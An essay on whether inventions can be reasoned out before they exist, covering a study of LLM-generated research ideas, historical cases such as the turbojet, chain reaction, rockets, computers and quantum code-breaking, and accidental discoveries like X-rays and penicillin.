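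The experimenters then used a language model to rewrite every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers could not easily tell which ideas came from the model. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas, and the difference was statistically significant. The model's ideas also seemed slightly less feasible, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

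In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 other researchers carried out some of these ideas. Each received a random idea from within their preferred topics, without being told whether a person or the model had produced it. Of the ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up in a short paper. They could change details such as which data to use, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

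The average scores out of ten, for the same 43 ideas, were:

| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost their lead as their scores fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than the scores of the people's ideas. Afterwards the people's ideas scored higher on all four measures, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance.

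The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments went well, and that otherwise there might be no paper. Once the work was done, nearly all of them considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers had almost entirely overlooked at the proposal stage.

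Changes to the plans explain only a little of the drop in scores. The model often proposed studies in which native speakers or experts would judge the results, and in six cases the researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic checks. When Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Selection may also have contributed, because the model had picked the ideas that looked best from a large number. If the reviewers were attracted to the same superficial features, the scores were likely to fall once the ideas were carried out.

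Three of the four average scores for people's ideas hardly changed after the work was done, but this does not show that experts can judge such work well in advance, because an average can stay the same while the individual judgements are wrong. If one idea scores 4 before the work and 6 after it, and another scores 6 and then 4, the average is 5 both times, although the reviewers first ranked the two ideas in the wrong order. Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation in most cases between an idea's scores before and after. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

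This supports a limited version of the research claim. For this kind of work, about a hundred hours of trying out an idea showed experts things they could not reliably judge from a proposal. The result is also small-scale evidence against the conception claim. Only one of the assigned ideas was so vague that carrying it out meant inventing the method. The others described a method well enough for a stranger to build it. But most of these methods were modest variations on known ones, so they are weak evidence about unprecedented technologies.

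The comparison between people and models is also becoming dated, because the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that developers have since far surpassed. Newer models might do better. That does not affect the finding about how poorly experts judged individual ideas in advance. Directly repeating the study with more projects, and in a field other than prompting, would strengthen that finding.

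Two papers address related questions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of models' ideas with the range in published papers, but does not test what happens when the models' ideas are carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses the figures from Si and colleagues as a worked example of how research develops. It lists two of their suggestions as still open: training a system to predict an experiment's outcome, and feeding results back into the next round of ideas.

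### Hours in the laboratory and years of work

The experiments on drawing and design are good evidence that familiar examples shape the first new ideas people have, including trained engineers. They also show that knowing about this influence does not always prevent it. Anyone planning to study a future technology should expect early descriptions to resemble existing machines too closely.

These experiments are much poorer evidence about what people can think of eventually. Volunteers have a set problem, little time, and no chance to build anything and see it fail. When Kepler tried to explain the orbit of Mars, he began with circles, like every astronomer before him. In an hour-long experiment, he would have seemed fixated on them. He then tried an egg-shaped curve, and reached the ellipse after several years because the other shapes did not match the observations.

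More time does not guarantee an escape from familiar ideas. A person who has spent ten years on one design may be more attached to it than a student is to a drawing seen ten minutes ago. Accurate measurements helped Kepler because he took them seriously. Calculations or tests on parts can sometimes help inventors in the same way.

The number of participants also matters. Suppose only one engineer in a thousand can readily think past familiar examples. An experiment with 31 people would have about a 3 per cent chance of including such a person, but a profession of a million engineers would contain a thousand. Experimenters who compare group averages would probably miss these people, although new kinds of machine may depend on them.

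The psychologists Robert Weber and Antolin Llorente tried to study a historical invention more directly in *Natural paths to invention* (1993). They asked people to judge routes by which earlier objects might have led to the wheeled cart, and to rank the order in which its parts might have been added. They hoped to find rules of thumb that inventors could use, but acknowledged that their four studies could not prove that the cart had developed in any of these ways. The participants had also seen carts, and it is much easier to put the steps towards an invention in order once you know the result. Inventors' dated drawings and calculations are therefore better evidence of what they could work out in advance.

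## Inventions worked out before anyone could build them

Patents and technical papers are dated, so historians can check how much an inventor had worked out before a machine existed. Such records survive for the jet engine, the nuclear chain reaction, the space rocket and the computer, and mathematicians are now producing them for the quantum computer. In every case, someone got much right in advance but also got something wrong or left something out.

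### The turbojet

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and expels the hot gas backward to push an aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The French engineer Maxime Guillaume applied for a patent on this arrangement in May 1921. He never built the engine, and it would not have run with the compressors of the time.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a perfect turbine would get 100 units of work from the hot gas and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both machines are 65 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 65 units but the compressor needs about 77 (50/0.65), so the engine cannot keep itself turning. At 80 per cent, the turbine delivers 80 and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 to push the aircraft. At 90 per cent, about 34 are left.

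In July 1926 Alan Griffith, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, wrote a report on how to reach such efficiencies. According to *Griffith's early ideas on turbomachinery aerodynamics* (Howell, 1976), Griffith believed that well-shaped blades could bring both machines above 90 per cent, and he gave formulae for designing them. Existing blades worked badly because they stalled, as a wing does when it tilts too steeply. Griffith intended his engine to turn a propeller, though histories often list the report as a step towards the turbojet. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, notes that he did not propose jet propulsion. He left the report unpublished, so outsiders could not build on it.

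Others had looked at jets and found them wasteful. In 1923 the American physicist Edgar Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, calculated the performance of a jet whose compressor was driven by a piston engine. At 250 miles an hour it would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and the machinery would be heavier. He concluded that jets could not compete at the speeds "now in prospect". His figures also showed that the disadvantage shrank as the aircraft flew faster. If we ignore the small mass of the fuel, the share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

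2v / (v + w)

where v is the speed of the aircraft and w is the speed at which the jet leaves it. For a jet that leaves at 1,500 miles an hour, the share is 29 per cent at 250 miles an hour and 50 per cent at 500. Anyone who expected much faster aircraft could have read Buckingham's report as encouragement.

As a Royal Air Force cadet in 1928, Frank Whittle wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft that discussed jets and gas turbines separately. About eighteen months later he thought of combining them, and he applied for a patent on 16 January 1930. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle (1945) recalled why he thought the usual objections did not apply. The cold air at high altitude would improve the balance between work gained and work spent, and the aircraft's own speed would do some of the compressing. The turbine also had to drive only the compressor, so its losses affected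 only part of the expanding gas. The Air Ministry turned him down because it thought the practical difficulties were too great. According to *The First Patent*, he later let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee.

In 1936 Whittle and his backers formed a company, Power Jets, with £2,000. They wanted a single-stage compressor to raise the pressure of the air about fourfold, when as far as they knew nobody had exceeded two and a half times. Whittle assumed that it would be 80 per cent efficient, while most engineers thought he would be lucky to get 65. The company first planned to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, but this looked slow and expensive, so it built a whole engine.

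Whittle's engine ran under its own power at the first attempt, on 12 April 1937, but it accelerated out of control to about half its full speed because fuel had pooled unnoticed in the combustion chamber. By August it had reached 13,600 revolutions a minute, against the 17,750 it was designed for. The fuel burned badly and the compressor performed far below expectations. Whittle's calculations had correctly shown that such an engine could run, but he had to build it to find out how far short of the design it would fall.

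In Germany, Hans von Ohain ran an experimental jet engine on hydrogen in September 1937, 16 years after Guillaume's patent application and seven years after Whittle's. An aircraft with one of von Ohain's engines flew in August 1939, nearly two years before one with a Whittle engine.

### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed what physicists had learned by firing particles at atoms. He warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine", according to the account in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). He was right about the methods he had described, because nearly every particle misses and the beam uses far more energy than the few hits release. Newspaper versions of the remark limited it to the means and knowledge of the day.

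The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to the next day, though historians dispute the timing. Szilard realised that nobody would need a beam if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it.

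The number two matters because of what happens when it multiplies. Suppose that each reaction sets off two more. One reaction leads to two, then four, and after 80 doublings to

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

Including all the earlier generations, the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions, and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. In a bomb each generation takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so nearly the whole kilogram would split in under a millionth of a second and release about as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT. The last ten generations would supply 99.9 per cent of that energy. If each reaction set off only one more, 80 steps would give 81 reactions, and the heat would be too small to notice. In real chains, the number of reactions less than doubles at each step because some neutrons escape.

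Szilard did not know which element to use for a chain reaction, and the patent application he filed in 1934 was mostly wrong. In its main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs two neutrons bound together and releases a single neutron, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and releases a bound pair. Nobody had shown that such pairs existed, and even if they did, the chain would never have grown. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two. The number of neutrons would then double at each step, but each step absorbs energy, so the chain would die out. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but he later removed that passage. He had picked them because they were radioactive, not because he expected their nuclei to split.

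Szilard did try beryllium, but the experiments failed. In a recollection on Web of Stories, a colleague explains that inaccurate atomic masses at the time had made beryllium's last neutron seem barely bound. The American Nuclear Society therefore overstates the case when it says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942, when a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. That reactor ran on uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin had discovered at the end of 1938.

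Szilard had his idea nine years before anyone built it, and fission was known for only the last four of those years. It is less clear how much his early start helped. When he heard about fission he knew at once what to look for, and by March 1939 he and Walter Zinn had detected extra neutrons from uranium. But a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot published the same finding that month without five years of preparation. Szilard was probably further ahead in thinking about the consequences. He had already arranged for his patent to be kept secret, and he was among the first to urge physicists not to publish and governments to pay attention.

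### Rockets into space

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, needed no undiscovered effect. In 1903 he published a calculation based on Newton's mechanics. When a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at speed w, its own speed rises by w × dm/m. Adding up these gains while the rocket burns its fuel gives the rocket equation:

Δv = w ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ is the mass when the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio that a journey requires:

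m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/w)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a rocket loses roughly another 1.6 to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so it needs a Δv of about 9.4. The exhaust from liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen leaves a good engine at about 4.4 kilometres a second. The mass ratio is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so fuel and oxygen must make up 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. Kerosene and oxygen, at 3.3 kilometres a second, need a ratio of about 17. Gunpowder, at about one kilometre a second, would need a ratio of about 12,000, or twelve tonnes at launch for every kilogram that reached orbit. Epoch AI cites this comparison as a success for exploratory engineering, because Tsiolkovsky had worked out that liquid fuels could reach the necessary speeds and gunpowder could not.

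Even a ratio of 17 is difficult, since it leaves only 6 per cent of the launch mass for tanks, engines and cargo together. Tsiolkovsky later analysed the remedy of dropping empty parts during the flight. Suppose a kerosene rocket has two stages that each supply half the speed, and each stage's tanks and engines make up a tenth of the total mass at the start of its burn. Each stage finishes its burn with 24 per cent of that mass, then drops the 10 per cent that is tanks and engines, leaving 14 per cent. After two stages, 14 per cent of 14 per cent, or about 2 per cent of the launch mass, reaches orbit as cargo. A single stage with the same proportions could not reach orbit even without cargo, because its tanks and engines would take up 10 per cent of the launch mass when only 6 per cent can remain after the burn.

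Tsiolkovsky never built a rocket, and his equation doesn't show how to pump liquid oxygen at high speed or keep an engine from melting. Engineers spent decades on these problems. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, but it rose only about twelve metres. A German V-2 reached space in 1944, 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and *Sputnik* reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after it.

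Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. The first satellite in such an orbit went up 19 years later. Clarke had the orbit right but expected people to live on board, partly because somebody would have to replace the radio valves. The transistor, which appeared two years after his article, removed that need.

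### Babbage's engine and Turing's machine

By 1837 the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine to be built of brass and steel. One part would store numbers and another would do arithmetic on them, much like the memory and processor in a modern computer. Punched cards, an idea he took from weaving looms, would control the machine, which could repeat steps or select the next one based on an earlier result.

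In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace set out step by step how Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine would calculate a series called the Bernoulli numbers. She also saw that the engine need not be confined to arithmetic, and suggested that it might compose music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. One line of her table of steps has a division the wrong way round, possibly because of a printer's mistake, and the first run on a working engine would have exposed the error.

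Babbage never built the engine. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay from Roots of Progress, argues that nobody could have built it with the technology of the day, and so does not count Babbage as the inventor of the computer. The essay dates the computer to the ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, and argues that the computer could not have come before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907. The ENIAC multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the best-known electromechanical machine, and the essay treats that speed as what made computers practical.

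The argument about speed is convincing, but the claim that the engine was unbuildable is less certain. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of another Babbage design, Difference Engine No. 2, with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make, and it worked. That machine is much simpler than the Analytical Engine, so its success does not show whether the Analytical Engine could have been built. It does suggest that funding and Babbage's quarrels with his engineer and the government may have mattered as much as the limits of Victorian metalworking.

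Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable machine, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, 104 years after Babbage's design. The gap is 108 years if only an electronic machine counts. Babbage's work is poor evidence that early study helps later builders, because Zuse knew nothing of it when he began and the ENIAC's designers did not work from it.

In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to settle a question in logic. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. This is the principle of a computer that stores its own program. Engineers in Manchester ran the first electronic one in 1948.

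Turing also proved a limit on what such machines can do. In its modern form, his result is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, just as any forecast is wrong about Popper's contrary lamp. Turing established this limit for all future computers before any existed, and it still holds. His model did not cover speed, cost or reliability, which took up most of the builders' time.

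### Codes that a quantum computer would break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, published a method for quickly finding the prime factors of a very large number on a quantum computer. A quantum computer stores information in the states of objects such as single atoms, which can combine several possibilities at once. Nobody had built a useful one, but Shor's method meant that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. RSA is secure only because ordinary computers would take far too long to factor numbers hundreds of digits long.

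The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, we pick another number, say 7, and write down the remainders when its powers are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Half of four is two, so we square 7 to get 49 and take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The factors are the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5. (Some starting numbers fail, and then we pick another.) For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Shor showed that a quantum computer could make the possibilities interfere, like overlapping waves, in a way that reveals the pattern's length.

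Peter Shor did not know how to build a machine accurate enough to run the quantum algorithm he published in 1994. Quantum states are easily disturbed, and some physicists thought errors would always ruin a long calculation. In 1995 Shor found a way to correct such errors by spreading one piece of information over several physical parts, called qubits, though this requires many more qubits. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, and a colleague estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA encryption with a common key size would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million. As of 2026, nobody has built a machine of that size.

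Cryptographers developed defences against quantum computers before anyone had built one that could break widely used encryption. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for encryption that would resist quantum computers, and it published the first three standards in August 2024. It chose a backup method in 2025, and its draft timetable would phase out RSA by 2035. The new methods run on ordinary computers. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from human users was already protected by one of them.

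Waiting for the machine would have been a mistake because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, put this as a simple inequality. If x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody has the machine, then people are already too late when

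x + y > z

Medical records that have to stay private for 25 years, in a system that takes ten years to replace, are at risk from any machine that arrives within 35 years.

Researchers also found flaws during these years. In 2022 two Belgian cryptographers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached a late round of the competition, in about an hour on one ordinary processor. Nobody can test the surviving methods against a large quantum computer, and somebody may yet find a quantum attack on them. If nobody ever builds the machine, the world will have spent a lot of money guarding against a threat that never arrived. Still, this case is hard to reconcile with the research claim, because cryptographers have studied a nonexistent machine closely enough to change how people encrypt their messages.

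### Drexler's molecular machines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering. As he defines it, an exploratory engineer uses known physical law to establish what machines are possible, even if nobody has the tools to make them. The design only has to work under pessimistic assumptions, so the designer leaves wide margins wherever the details are uncertain. It need not be cheap, better than its rivals, or the one people eventually build. A design that would work sets a lower bound on what future machines can do. The method doesn't predict when a machine will be built, and often doesn't show how people could come to build it. Tsiolkovsky's comparison of fuels is a good example, although he made it long before Drexler named the method.

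Drexler's own subject was machines that build things molecule by molecule. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described tiny factories in which stiff arms press reactive molecules into place in a vacuum. An obvious worry is that heat makes everything at this scale shake. For an arm of stiffness k at absolute temperature T, the typical error in the position of its tip is

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature k_B T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would therefore be out by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. On this calculation, thermal shaking alone does not rule out such an arm.

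Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought that the molecular assemblers Eric Drexler had proposed could not be built, and gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room around it for enough "fingers" to control them all. The fingers are also made of atoms, so the piece they are holding may stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. Living cells contain molecular machines that assemble proteins without such fingers, which shows that positioning whole molecules can be enough.

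In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and makes only what water-based chemistry allows. He argued that Drexler's factories could not make steel or silicon if they used this machinery, and that Drexler otherwise had to explain what would control the reactions. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would control them.

Smalley's first objection addressed a design that Drexler had not proposed, but his second was stronger. Even if an arm holds a molecule in the right place, the molecule may react in the wrong way, and calculating how far the arm shakes cannot rule that out. Experimenters have since used microscope tips to move and bond individual atoms, which shows that single steps are possible, though slow. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error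 rates or speed of such factories, and recommended experiments. That judgement still seems fair, since nobody has built such a factory or proved that it cannot work.

Other exploratory engineers are even more ambitious. Epoch AI describes how Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg started from a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise every galaxy it can reach. A calculation like this has many steps, most of which nobody can test for a long time, whereas the arithmetic of a rocket has only a few and Goddard could test the engine in a field.

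### How long the ideas waited

| Device | Reasoned description | First working example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Chicago reactor, 1942 | 9 years |
| Stored-program computer | Turing, 1936 | Manchester, 1948 | 12 years |
| Turbojet | Guillaume, 1921 | Whittle's engine, 1937 | 16 years |
| Relay satellite in fixed position | Clarke, 1945 | 1964 | 19 years |
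| Rocket into space | Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | V-2, 1944 | 41 years |
| Rocket into orbit | Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | *Sputnik*, 1957 | 54 years |
| Programmable computer | Babbage, 1837 | Zuse's Z3, 1941 | 104 years |
| Code-breaking quantum computer | Shor, 1994 | None by 2026 | At least 32 years |
| Molecular factory | Drexler, 1992 | None by 2026 | At least 34 years |

Some of these intervals depend on judgement. Szilard's description was conditional on an element he could not name, so a strict historian might count only from the discovery of fission. Whittle gave fuller reasons than a patent for a layout needs, so the same historian might prefer his seven years to Guillaume's sixteen. The conception claim fails whichever dates are used, because each machine was described, with at least some of its principles, before it was built.

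The evidence better supports the claim that nobody has conceived of a specific technology hundreds of years ahead with a meaningful grasp of how it would work. The longest lead time in the table is about a century. The best candidate for a counterexample is probably Isaac Newton's artificial satellite. In a book published in 1728, after his death, Newton imagined a cannon on a very high mountain. The faster the ball leaves the cannon, the further it travels before landing, and at a high enough speed it circles the earth without landing. *Sputnik* orbited the earth 229 years after the book's publication.

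Newton knew why a satellite stays up, and the speed it needs can be calculated from his theory. But no cannon of his time could have come near that speed, and he was explaining the moon's motion, not proposing a launch. His work refutes the claim if it is only about understanding how a device works once it is in place, but not if it also requires a workable way to get the device there. The person who made the claim never specified which standard applies, so Newton's example can't settle the dispute.

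Babbage's machine was not built for a hundred years, although people wanted calculations and had the mechanics. This also makes an estimate of "hundreds of years" more plausible than it sounds. A technology that needs several undiscovered effects could easily take longer than Babbage's, though probably no one can describe such a technology well today.

### The ideas that people forgot

Most of the cases in the table are famous because the machines worked, so the table is a poor guide to how often such work succeeds. It can still refute the claim that nothing new can be conceived before it exists, because one genuine case is enough to do that.

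Designs that failed are harder to find, but some were just as carefully reasoned. In 1670 the Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi designed an airship lifted by four large copper spheres with the air pumped out. He knew that air has weight and calculated correctly that a big enough sphere of thin copper would weigh less than the air it displaced. He failed to see that the surrounding air would crush it. A copper shell can float only if its thickness is no more than about 1/22,000 of its radius, and even a perfect sphere that thin would buckle under less than a hundredth of atmospheric pressure. The Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon in 1783 by filling it with hot air, whose pressure balanced that of the air outside.

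Lana got one principle right and overlooked another, as Szilard did with beryllium. A reader in 1934 who had only their papers would have had trouble telling which deserved more attention. Calculations showing that an invention won't work can also mislead. Buckingham's was sound for the aircraft he considered, but anyone who remembered only the conclusion would have given up on jets too soon.

The opposite failure, in which nobody thinks of a machine that could be built, leaves no papers. Besides the flying shuttle, The Roots of Progress lists stirrups, which may have appeared some 4,300 years after people domesticated horses, though according to the site this case needs better analysis. Closer study often shortens such gaps. The first forerunner of the bicycle seemed to be made only of wood and iron, both ancient materials, until somebody pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings.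 Even so, according to The Roots of Progress, a gap of a decade or more is normal after a key technology, and two or three decades is normal after a scientific discovery. By that measure many of the lead times in the table are ordinary, since an inventor who describes a machine as soon as its principle is known will usually be some decades early.

### Several inventors at once

Different people often invent the same thing at the same time, which would seldom happen if inventions came only from rare flashes of genius. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and historians have counted 23 inventors of light bulbs before Edison. The writer Kevin Kelly collects such cases in *Progression of the Inevitable* and concludes that each invention is bound to appear once the technologies it depends on exist.

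Kelly is sometimes careless. He suggests that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who died in 1829, might have discovered natural selection if Darwin and Wallace had died young. But he also reports more systematic evidence. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American scientists, and 62 per cent believed someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes between people who claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. In 45 per cent of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other. These disputes were selected for being close, so they show that near-ties happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

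Wartime secrecy created something closer to an experiment. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. They used different notation and assumptions, and four of the teams largely ignored the result as mere theory. But all six had read the same physics up to 1939, so they were independent only after that.

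Whether any of this makes an invention inevitable is another matter. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and found that the numbers of co-discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare events that happen independently. Suppose that each idea whose time has come attracts one discoverer on average. The Poisson formula then gives these proportions:

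| Discoverers in the period | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

So simultaneous discovery would be common even though more than a third of the ideas were missed for a time. Simonton's pattern fits a world where chance plays a large part in discovery, and in such a world we would expect some inventions to come late, like those on the Roots of Progress list.

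The turbojet is an uncertain example of independent invention, because some later designs may have drawn on Frank Whittle's British patent. *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* (Ian Whittle, 2010) lists proposals from Sweden, Germany, Russia, the United States and Japan between 1933 and 1943, many with unconfirmed dates. It also states that German officials bought copies of the patent after its publication in 1931 and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers. Ian Whittle is Frank Whittle's son and has an interest in the question, but anyone could read the patent once it was published.

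Machines tend to appear soon after their parts do, as the idea of the adjacent possible suggests, and descriptions of machines seem to appear soon after the principles they depend on. James Dewar first liquefied hydrogen in 1898, five years before Tsiolkovsky proposed it as a fuel. Szilard had his idea a year after the discovery of the neutron, and Shor's method came nine years after David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer. Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in Germany also worked out the rocket equation independently, before anyone had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. These people needed the principle, which in most cases somebody else had only recently supplied, but they didn't need the machine or even most of its components.

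## Discoveries nobody was looking for

Inventors rely on principles that other people have discovered, and some of those people were looking for something else. The Berlin chemists whose discovery of fission made Szilard's chain reaction feasible had set out to learn whether uranium turned into radium when neutrons struck it. Scholars call this unintended discovery, or serendipity, which means finding something valuable without looking for it, or finding it by an unplanned route. Some people conclude from such cases that research cannot aim at what does not exist yet. How well the cases support that conclusion depends partly on how much of the work was luck.

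### Röntgen's X-rays

In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was repeating other people's experiments with cathode rays, which flow through a nearly airless glass tube under high voltage. Philipp Lenard had shown that these rays could leave the tube through a thin aluminium window, but they travelled only a few centimetres in air. On 8 November Röntgen covered a tube with black card to keep its light in and noticed a nearby fluorescent screen glowing. The screen still glowed when it was two metres away, much farther than cathode rays could travel in air.

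Röntgen found the rays by accident, but he spent the next seven weeks studying them by putting things between the tube and the screen. The rays went through a book of about a thousand pages, but 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped nearly all of them. Unlike cathode rays, they did not bend near a magnet. They also darkened photographic plates, and on 22 December he used them to photograph the bones in his wife's hand. He submitted a paper six days later, and within weeks doctors were using X-rays to examine broken bones.

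A similar accident had happened earlier without leading to a discovery. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, and a photographer accidentally made an X-ray picture while working near a tube like Röntgen's. They could not explain the two round shadows on the plate, and put it away until they heard about his discovery.

Karl Popper thought that Röntgen's discovery was not really accidental either. Buzzoni's *Serendipity between psychology and logic of scientific discovery* quotes Popper's view that Röntgen, Fleming and others were each "searching for an effect of the kind he found". Popper was partly right, since Röntgen was studying rays from tubes and had a screen that could reveal them. But Röntgen was not looking for rays that pass through flesh, so Arthur C. Clarke had good reason to put X-rays on his list of inventions nobody had expected.

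### From Fleming's plate to a drug

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday and looked through some old culture plates. Mould had got into one of them, and the bacteria near it were dissolving. This took unusual luck, because penicillin, which the mould produced, acts on bacteria while they are growing and does little to colonies that have already formed. The mould must therefore have started growing first. The bacteriologist Ronald Hare later found from weather records that a cool spell that summer could have allowed this.

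Fleming was also unusually ready to notice antibacterial effects. Yaqub (2016) recounts in *Serendipity* that a drop from Fleming's runny nose had once fallen on a plate and destroyed some of the bacteria there. This led him to discover lysozyme, a natural antibacterial substance, and made him alert to similar effects.

Fleming grew the mould, showed that its juice killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria without harming healthy animals, and published his results in 1929. But he did not try the juice on infected animals, and his assistants could not purify the active substance, which broke down easily. He mostly used it to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures, and ten years after the accident there was still no drug.

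The drug came from a planned project. In the late 1930s Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, decided to study the substances that microbes produce against one another, and Chain found Fleming's paper while reading for the project. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out a way to extract penicillin. On 25 May 1940 Florey gave eight mice a deadly dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated a dying policeman, who improved for several days but died after the supply ran out.

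Manufacturers then needed a mould that made more penicillin, and a laboratory in Illinois was collecting moulds from many places to find one. Mary Hunt, an aide there, noticed a suitable mould on a rotten cantaloupe at a market. Yaqub counts this as another accident. Nobody could have predicted which melon would carry the mould, but the laboratory was deliberately looking for one like it.

### A protein that kept turning up

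In the late 1980s, Peter Agre of Johns Hopkins University was trying to isolate the protein behind the Rh blood groups. A second protein kept appearing in his samples. According to Yaqub, Agre first took it for a contaminant or a breakdown product, but then it also turned up in other kinds of cell. A haematologist he consulted suggested that it might form a channel through the cell membrane.

Physiologists had suspected for decades that some cells had water channels, because water crossed their membranes faster than it could seep through, but nobody had found one. Agre's team made frog eggs produce the protein and put them in fresh water. Ordinary frog eggs let in very little water, but these swelled and burst within minutes. The team published the result in 1992, and Agre shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2003. He had not been looking for a water channel, but he knew to test for one because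 other people had been.

### Four kinds of unintended discovery

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754 from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, now Sri Lanka, who kept discovering things "which they were not in quest of". The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word into the social sciences in the 1940s, using it for cases in which a researcher observes something "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic" that prompts a new theory. Röntgen's glowing screen fits this well. He had not anticipated it, cathode rays could not explain it, and it mattered far beyond his own experiment.

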